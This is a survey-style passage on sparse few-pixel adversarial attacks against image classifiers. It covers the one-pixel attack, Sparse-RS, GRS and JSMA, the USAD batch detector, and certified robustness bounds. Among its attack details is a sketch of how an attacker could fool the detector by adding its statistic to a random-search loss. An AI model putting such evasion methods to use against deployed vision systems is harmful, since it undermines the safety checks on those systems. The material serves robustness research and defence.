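However, GRS also uses these gradients and still succeeds, so the researchers attribute the failure to the rule for accepting changes. When they made GRS accept every proposal on the sTRADES model, robust accuracy rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, making the attack weaker than Sparse-PGD. The two explanations are compatible, because the gradients lead to poor proposals and an attack that accepts all of them can't recover.

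A slightly reversed ranking could help an attacker. A correlation of −0.24 is about as far from zero as the positive correlations on many other CIFAR-10 models, so an attack that favoured the pixels with the lowest gradient scores might do better than GRS. Running GRS with its ranking reversed would be a simple way to test this.

The natural next step for defenders is to train against an attack that rejects any change that weakens it. This is difficult within 20 steps because random swaps need dozens or hundreds of queries to make much progress. Every extra step also adds computation to each of the 39,000 updates.

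### Detecting attacked images in batches

A defender can also try to detect the attack instead of making the model more robust. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with a statistical test that compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of images known to be clean. The test raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't identify which images in the batch are altered.

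The comparison uses features, the values in the last hidden layer of the classifier, and combines two measurements. The first is how widely the features are spread. For a set of images, the spread V is the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity of two different images, and the statistic is the squared difference

(V of the clean set − V of the batch)².

If each image's similarity to itself is 1 and the average similarity between different images is 0.8 in the clean set and 0.7 in the batch, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.3 and the statistic is 0.01.

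The second measurement tests how stable the features are. The detector adds random noise to each image several times and records how the features vary together. Attacked images often lie close to a decision boundary, where a little noise may change the features more than usual.

To set the threshold, the detector pools the clean images with the batch, repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates the combined statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the value for the actual batch is higher than about 95% of the values from the random splits, which keeps false alarms on clean batches at about 5%.

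Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 images altered by Sparse-PGD, with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. The spread measurement alone and the full detector each caught essentially every batch. Large changes to a few pixels evidently leave clear traces in the features. The detector did less well on video, catching 81.5% of 65 clips altered by a sparse video attack, with no false alarms.

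The batches in their standard tests contain only attacked images, which makes the task much easier. For l∞ attacks with changes of up to 4/255, they also tested batches that included clean images. The full detector caught every batch of 50 when all the images were attacked, 90% of batches when 20 were, and 35% when 10 were. Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the share of attacked images requires about four times as much data for the same reliability. An attacker who needs only one error can hide a single altered image among many ordinary ones. The test can also react to harmless changes in the data, because it only checks whether the batch differs from the reference set.

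### Could a sparse attacker evade the detector?

Zhou and colleagues tested attackers who know about the detector and try to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's statistic low. With batches of 10 images, the share of attacks caught by the spread measurement alone fell from 100% to 18.6%. The full detector still caught 81.8%, and it caught all of them with batches of 30. Noise stability was harder to fake than spread, so combining the measurements helps.

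These adaptive attacks changed every pixel by up to 4/255, so they are weak evidence about sparse attackers. An attacker could easily adapt a random search such as Sparse-RS by adding the detector's statistic to the loss and keeping a swap only if the sum falls. This works even if the detector has no usable gradient. The attacker could also continue after the first error until the image is further from the decision boundary, where its features should be more stable under noise. But a budget of 10 or 20 pixels leaves less freedom to fool both the classifier and the detector, so the attack might need more pixels. Testing a sparse attack optimized against both would show how many it needs.

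Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggested detecting the attacker's search for an adversarial image rather than the image itself. A black-box attacker usually sends a model dozens or thousands of nearly identical images before one succeeds, so a service could check its incoming queries for such a series. This doesn't help against attackers who have their own copy of the model or who prepare their images on a similar one.

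## How many pixels a prediction depends on

Success rates describe attacks, while the corresponding property of the model is r, the smallest number of pixels in an image that an attacker has to change to cause an error. The number of pixels changed in a successful attack is an upper bound on r. A lower bound requires a proof, because one attack's failure doesn't show that all others would fail.

A model with a small r can still use many pixels. In the four-pixel classifier, three pixels affect the margin, but r is 2.

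Running several strong attacks and taking the lowest result gives the best upper bound on r. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested three CIFAR-10 models, and the table shows their robust accuracy under GRS or sparse-AutoAttack, whichever was stronger.

| Pixel budget | Standard model | l∞-robust PreActResNet-18 | l2-robust ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6% | not tested | not tested |
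| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22.5% | 31.3% |
| 15 | not tested | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| 20 | not tested | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 30 | not tested | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Changing three pixels is enough to make the standard model wrong on about four fifths of the images, including the few it gets wrong without an attack. The robust models take more pixels to fool, but changing 30 pixels, or 3% of the image, makes them wrong on almost all the images.

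### Errors from a single pixel

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan looked for images where changing one pixel is enough to cause an error (r = 1). At RandAdv's strongest setting, p = 100, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 images were critical, meaning that changing any one of them caused an error. Critical pixels were rarer on MNIST, where most pixels belong to the background, and on the larger STL10 photographs.

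The 80% figure is weak evidence about real pictures, because p = 100 is far outside the valid range. In images scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, 100 is 200 times the brightest value. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 2, and the margin falls by 0.05 for each unit of brightness in one pixel. No valid change to this pixel lowers the margin by more than 0.05, but setting it to 100 lowers the margin by about 5, which is enough to change the prediction. The test therefore detects almost any pixel that has even a weak influence in the right direction.

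CornerSearch gives a more realistic estimate of how many pixels a prediction depends on, because it tests every pixel at every corner colour, where each channel is at its minimum or maximum. It changed a median of two pixels in its successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, so changing one pixel to a corner colour was enough for at most half of those images.

### The one-pixel attack

The best-known test of the one-pixel case is the score-based attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). It uses differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidates at once. Each candidate specifies a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.

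The attack starts with 400 random candidates. In every round it creates a challenger for each of them by combining three random members of the population:

challenger = x₁ + 0.5 · (x₂ − x₃).

If the three have horizontal positions of 10, 20 and 14, the challenger's position is 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 13. The same rule sets the vertical position and the colour. The challenger replaces the old candidate only if it does better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability. At first the candidates are far apart, so the search makes large jumps. The jumps shrink as the candidates gather around promising pixels. The attack runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 evaluations.

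Su and colleagues tested three networks on the original CIFAR-10 test set and on a version from the competition site Kaggle, which contains images altered by blurring, rotation, clipping or added bad pixels.

| Network | Kaggle images, one-pixel attack | Kaggle images, random pixels | Original images, one-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network-in-Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
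| VGG-16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The success rates on the original images are a better measure of one-pixel sensitivity because Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images in that set, as did the later study *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019). On the Kaggle set, Su and colleagues also attacked images that the networks had misclassified, treating the network's prediction as the correct label. Their statement that changing one pixel is enough to change the prediction for most natural images is true only of the Kaggle set.

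It is also unclear how much differential evolution helps. Su and colleagues say that random search made 100 attempts per image, but also that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If random search had only 100 attempts, much of the gap between the two methods may come from that smaller number.

For images this small, CornerSearch's exhaustive first step would be simpler than differential evolution. The same 8,192 evaluations work for every target class, while differential evolution used 12,400 to 20,000 on average on the Kaggle images. Differential evolution can find intermediate colours, but it can also miss pixels.

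On ImageNet, the one-pixel attack fooled AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 16.04% of 150 photographs. The wrong class received an average probability of 22.91%. The attack used fewer evaluations than the 51,529 pixels in each photograph, so the true share of photographs on which changing one pixel can fool the network may be higher.

Flipping a single bit of one pixel can be enough to change a prediction. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, used the one-pixel attack to find ten sensitive pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse, then flipped the bits of those pixels one at a time. Nineteen of the flips caused an error. Ten pixels with three eight-bit channels have 240 bits, so about one flip in 13 caused an error. The paper shows only three images and gives no success rate, so this is evidence that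 such errors exist but not that they are common.

### What the one-pixel studies leave out

In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies from 2017 to 2026 and found that most of the attacks rely on differential evolution. They criticise the field for testing on too few kinds of data, relying on toy benchmarks and measuring success inconsistently. They also find too little work on whether the attacks transfer between models, and they list the vulnerability of vision transformers as a priority for future research.

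The lack of work on transformers is partly due to the search terms Morshed and colleagues used, "one-pixel attack" and "single-pixel attack", which can easily miss papers on larger budgets. BruSLeAttack, GreedyPixel, σ-zero and GRS were tested on transformers, but with budgets of more than one pixel or no fixed budget. We therefore still don't know how often a single pixel fools a transformer, though an exhaustive test could answer most of that question. The 401,408 evaluations for a 224 × 224 photograph take under seven minutes at 1,000 per second.

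The review also states that changing one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". The results on AlexNet don't support this for ImageNet, since most attacks failed and the successful ones produced low confidence.

### Some classes are easier to attack than others

The number of pixels an attack must change differs widely between classes, which an average doesn't show. Papernot and colleagues broke down the results of JSMA, their saliency-map attack, by original digit and target digit. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. The digits 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach as targets, and 1 and 7 were very hard.

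To compare pairs of classes, they defined a hardness measure that combines the number of changed pixels with the success rate. They ran the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. For each limit they recorded the success rate τ and the average share of changed pixels ε. The hardness of turning digit s into digit t is then

H(s, t) = Σ (τₙ₊₁ − τₙ) · (εₙ + εₙ₊₁)/2,

where n runs over the limits in increasing order. If raising the limit increases the success rate from 50% to 90% and the average change from 2% to 4% of the pixels, this step adds 0.4 × 3% = 1.2%. A pair gets a high value if most of its images need many changed pixels.

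The formula leaves out images that the attack never breaks. If ε is always 3%, a pair whose success rate rises from 0 to 100% gets a hardness of 3%, while one whose rate stops at 50% gets only 1.5%, although it is harder to attack. The omission matters little if nearly all attacks succeed at the highest limit, but it could understate the hardness of the most resistant pairs.

The hardness values also depend on the attack. In this experiment, JSMA could only brighten pixels, which adds ink to a digit. This can turn a 1 into an 8, but turning an 8 into a 1 would normally require removing ink. An attack that can also darken pixels might rank the pairs differently.

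Papernot and colleagues found that the main difficulty was getting an image out of its original class. After that, reaching the target class took about the same number of changes for easy and hard pairs of classes. Some digits were harder to move out of their class because the network classified them with more confidence.

Su and colleagues found that changing a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image of a cat could often make a classifier label it a dog, but hardly ever a car. Most pairs of classes were about equally easy to confuse in both directions. Some were not. For example, ships were often misclassified as airplanes, but the reverse was rare.

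### Predicting resistance without an attack

Computing hardness requires thousands of attacks, so Papernot and colleagues proposed an estimate that takes less computation. This estimate, the adversarial distance, is the share of pixels in the original image that have zero saliency for the target class. If 98 of 784 pixels have positive saliency, the distance is 1 − 98/784 = 0.875. Papernot and colleagues actually counted pairs of pixels, because JSMA chooses pixels in pairs. A value close to 1 means that changing most pixels would not move the prediction towards the target class, so the attack should be difficult.

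The distances, averaged over 1,000 images, showed a pattern similar to that of the hardness values. Papernot and colleagues suggest using the smallest distance over all images and targets to measure the whole network's robustness.

But the adversarial distance depends only on how many pixels have positive saliency, not on how much each one helps the attack or how large the margin is. In the four-pixel classifier, with margin m = 3 − 2a − b − c − 2bc, three of the four pixels have positive saliency, so the distance is 0.25. If the constant were 30 instead of 3, the margin would never fall below 24 and no change to the pixels could cause an error, yet the distance would still be 0.25. The distance may help to compare similar images on one network, but it is a poor guide to whether a network is robust.

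### Comparing models under the strongest attacks

GRS and sparse-AutoAttack each succeed on some images where the other fails, so the share of images that withstand both attacks is the best available upper bound on robustness. The table shows this share for the five ImageNet models.

| Model | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
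| Robust ResNet-50, model A | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50, model B | 14.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Robust XCiT | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

The three robust convolutional networks did little better than the standard one at 20 pixels, and the ResNet-18 did worse. Their l∞ training seems to have given them little protection against sparse attacks. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training helped much more.

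Attacks on robust models need fairly similar numbers of pixels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though the ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many pixels. When limited to 20 pixels, attacks failed on 2.6–11.1% of images for the nine robust CIFAR-10 models and 9.5–16.9% for the robust convolutional networks for ImageNet. Percentages of an image can therefore be misleading when comparing datasets, because 20 pixels make up 2% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.04% of an ImageNet photograph.

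At every budget, XCiT, the only transformer among the five, still classified far more images correctly under attack than the others did. The comparison doesn't show whether its architecture is the reason, because the models come from different groups that used different training methods. The models may also differ in accuracy on unaltered photographs, which affects these figures.

On CIFAR-10, an XCiT, which is a transformer, still classified 7.4% of images correctly under a 20-pixel attack. The four convolutional networks trained against l∞ attacks classified 2.6–4.2% correctly, but one trained against l2 attacks reached 11.1%. Training can therefore matter at least as much as the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network. A fair comparison of the two architectures would train both at a similar size, on the same data and against the same attack.

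XCiT's result on ImageNet is also the least certain. At 50 pixels, one of GRS and sparse-AutoAttack succeeded where the other failed on 80 of the 1,000 images, compared with at most 31 for any other model. When two strong attacks differ this often, both have probably missed other vulnerable images, so the true robust accuracy may be well below 23.4%.

### A geometric argument for why a few inputs are enough

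Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that changing about as many input values as there are classes should be enough to make a classifier predict any chosen class. They begin with a classifier that divides the space of images with flat boundaries. Each boundary has a linear expression that is positive on one side and negative on the other, so a pattern of signs identifies each region.

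With 20 boundaries there are 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. Changing one input by a large amount pushes each expression up or down, depending on the sign of that input's weight in the expression. If the signs are random, it takes about a million inputs before one is likely to push all 20 expressions in the desired directions.

Two inputs give far more options because the attacker can vary the ratio between their changes. Each pair can produce 40 sign patterns, and n inputs form about n²/2 pairs, so there are enough combinations once

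n²/2 × 40 ≈ 2²⁰, or n ≈ 229.

The patterns of different pairs overlap, so this is only a rough estimate. In an experiment with 250 inputs, the pairs produced about 35% of all patterns, and this share grew quickly as inputs were added.

The argument for neural networks works differently. It applies to networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means that it divides the space of images into regions and acts as a linear function within each one. For a network with m classes, the method works as follows:

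1. Choose any image of the target class and draw a straight line to it from the original image. Record how the network's m scores change along the line.
2. Choose m inputs of the original image and freeze all the others.
3. In the current linear region, solve m equations to find the change to these inputs that moves the scores a little further along the recorded path.
4. At the edge of the region, set up the new equations and continue until the scores match those of the target image.

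The method may make thousands of changes, but only to the same m inputs, so the l0 distance never exceeds m. This restriction would not limit the l2 distance, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

The search can get stuck at the edge of a region if the equations on each side send it back to the other. One more input gives it the freedom to get past the edge, so Shamir and colleagues expect m + 1 inputs to be enough.

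They tested this on MNIST, where m + 1 is 11, using a small network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. They picked the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. By changing only these pixels in an image of a 7, they made the network classify it as each of the other digits. Many runs failed, and none succeeded with ten pixels.

### Pixel values have limits

The main weakness of the argument is that it allows inputs to take any value. Suppose an attacker needs to lower the score for "cat" by 4 and raise the score for "dog" by 3 using two pixels, u and v. If the equations are

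2u + v = −4 and u + 3v = 3,

the solution is u = −3 and v = 2. Both changes are impossible in an image with values from 0 to 1. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't apply directly to images for this reason.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, show that the problem arises even in a very simple classifier. Suppose it has d inputs between −1 and 1, its output is a weighted sum of at least 1, and no weight is larger than 1/√d. Changing s inputs by at most δ each can lower the output by at most sδ/√d. To bring it to zero, the attacker needs

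s ≥ √d/δ.

Each input value can change by at most 2 and remain valid. An attack must therefore change at least 14 values in an image with 784, and at least 194 in an ImageNet photograph with 150,528. If there were no limit on the size of each value, changing one could be enough.

Real networks can be easier to fool than the linear classifier in this example. The σ-zero attack fooled a standard ImageNet model on 99.7% of images by changing at most 100 channel values, about half the minimum needed to fool the linear classifier. A trained network's weights may be less evenly spread, and the effect of changing one input can depend on the values of others.

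For networks with many classes, the geometric argument overestimates how many pixels an attacker needs to change. With 1,000 classes, it gives 1,001 inputs, or about 334 colour pixels. Sparse-RS made networks predict a randomly chosen class on more than 95% of ImageNet photographs by changing 150 pixels. The geometric estimate is higher because the method reproduces all 1,000 scores of another image, while an attacker only has to give the target class the highest score.

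Shamir and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training shouldn't affect whether such examples exist. This may be true if inputs can take any value. But when pixel values had to stay valid, the strongest attacks failed to break many images with 20 pixels after sparse adversarial training, so the limits on pixel values probably matter.

Shamir and colleagues also could not prove that the search always reaches its goal, because it might take ever smaller steps towards a point partway along the path. Their argument does not directly cover transformers either, because attention multiplies values that depend on the input and so is not piecewise linear.

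### Later theories measure distance differently

Later theoretical work mostly deals with l2 distance and doesn't predict pixel counts. Daniely and Schacham prove that most ReLU networks with random weights and layers that get narrower have adversarial examples at an l2 distance of roughly the image's l2 norm divided by √d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to networks whose layers don't have to get narrower.

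In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation for why small changes to an image can fool trained networks. Natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In their model, training first moves the decision boundary close to this surface, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Because the boundary is so close, a short step away from the surface is enough to cross it.

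This explanation fits dense attacks best, because a typical direction away from the surface changes every pixel slightly. It is also compatible with sparse attacks. If the surface has a tenth as many dimensions as the image space, on average 90% of the squared length of a change to a single input value lies in directions away from the surface. But the explanation doesn't predict how many such changes an attacker needs to cross the boundary.

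### Proving a lower bound by hiding pixels

Showing that r is larger than some number requires a guarantee that covers every possible attack. Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain one in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Their classifier keeps a small random set of pixels, hides the rest and uses a network to classify what remains. It repeats this many times with different sets and predicts the class with the most votes.

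An attacker can influence a vote only if the classifier keeps at least one of the changed pixels. If the image has d pixels, the classifier keeps e of them and the attacker changes k, the probability of this is

Δ = 1 − (d − k choose e) / (d choose e).

In the worst case, the attacker turns this whole share of the votes from the correct class to its strongest rival. The prediction is safe if

correct class's share − Δ > rival's share + Δ.

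If the other classes' vote shares are unknown, one of them might have all the remaining votes, so the correct class needs more than 50% + Δ of the votes. The table gives the values for an MNIST digit when the classifier keeps 45 of the 784 pixels.

| Changed pixels | Votes the attacker can influence (Δ) | Share the correct class must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 75.6% |
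| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 9 | 41.4% | 91.4% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | no guarantee possible |

If 90% of the votes are for the correct digit, no change to eight pixels can alter the prediction. If the defender also knows that the next most common digit has only 4%, the guarantee extends to nine pixels, because 90% − 41.4% is more than 4% + 41.4%. In practice, the defender estimates these shares from a sample of votes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

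Keeping fewer pixels could allow the guarantee to cover more changed pixels. With 20 pixels kept instead of 45, it could cover up to 26, but the network would have to recognise a digit from 2.6% of the image. The guarantee also applies only to the voting classifier, not to an ordinary network that sees the whole image.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022) tighten the calculation in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* and extend it to a model's top few guesses. To push the correct class out of the top three, an attacker has to lift three rivals above it, and these rivals have to share the votes that the attacker can influence. Suppose the correct class has 60% of the votes and four rivals have 10% each. Keeping the correct class in first place requires

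60% − Δ > 10% + Δ,

so Δ must be below 25%, which allows four changed pixels in the MNIST example. For the top three, the condition is

60% − Δ > (30% + Δ)/3,

so Δ can be almost 37.5%, which allows seven. On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues guaranteed that the correct class stayed in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker could change five pixels.

### Checking every set of pixels

Exact verifiers give lower bounds for ordinary networks. Verification is difficult because there are so many sets of pixels to check. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) describes Calzone, a verifier that reduces the work by testing larger sets. If no change to a set of 28 pixels can cause an error, no change to any smaller set within it can either.

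A set of 28 pixels contains 378 pairs, so about 800 such sets could in principle cover all 306,936 pairs in an MNIST image. Calzone checks each large set with an existing l∞ verifier, allowing every pixel in the set to take any valid value. If a set fails, Calzone covers it with smaller sets and checks those.

The four-pixel classifier shows how this works for single-pixel changes. The verifier divides the pixels into the sets {a, d} and {b, c}. Changing both a and d can lower the margin only to 1, so neither pixel can cause an error alone. Changing both b and c can lower it to −1, so the verifier checks them separately, and neither can lower the margin below 2. No single pixel can therefore cause an error, which proves that r is at least 2. An attack that changes both b and c succeeds, so r is exactly 2.

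Calzone handles up to five changed pixels, usually in minutes, though the hardest cases take hours. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents CoVerD, which chooses more efficient coverings and is up to about five times as fast as Calzone on average. Attack tests on larger networks allow 20 to 100 changed pixels, far more than either method handles.

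### The gap between proofs and attacks

On their MNIST classifier, Levine and Feizi found a median guarantee of 8 pixels, while the attacks they tried needed a median of 31. For a typical digit, r, the smallest number of changed pixels that can alter the prediction, is therefore between 9 and 31.

The true value could be close to either end. The guarantee assumes that every vote the attacker can influence changes in the worst possible way, which is unlikely for a real network. But the attacks tested are older than Sparse-RS, which found many more errors than earlier attacks on ABS, another robust digit classifier, so a modern attack might well need fewer than 31 pixels.

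On ImageNet, their median guarantee was 16 pixels. The strongest attacks of November 2026, changing 20 pixels, failed on only 15.0% of images on the standard ResNet-50. The two figures come from different classifiers, so they don't bound the same r. For the ResNet-50, the attacks give upper bounds for most images, but no available proof gives a lower bound close to them.
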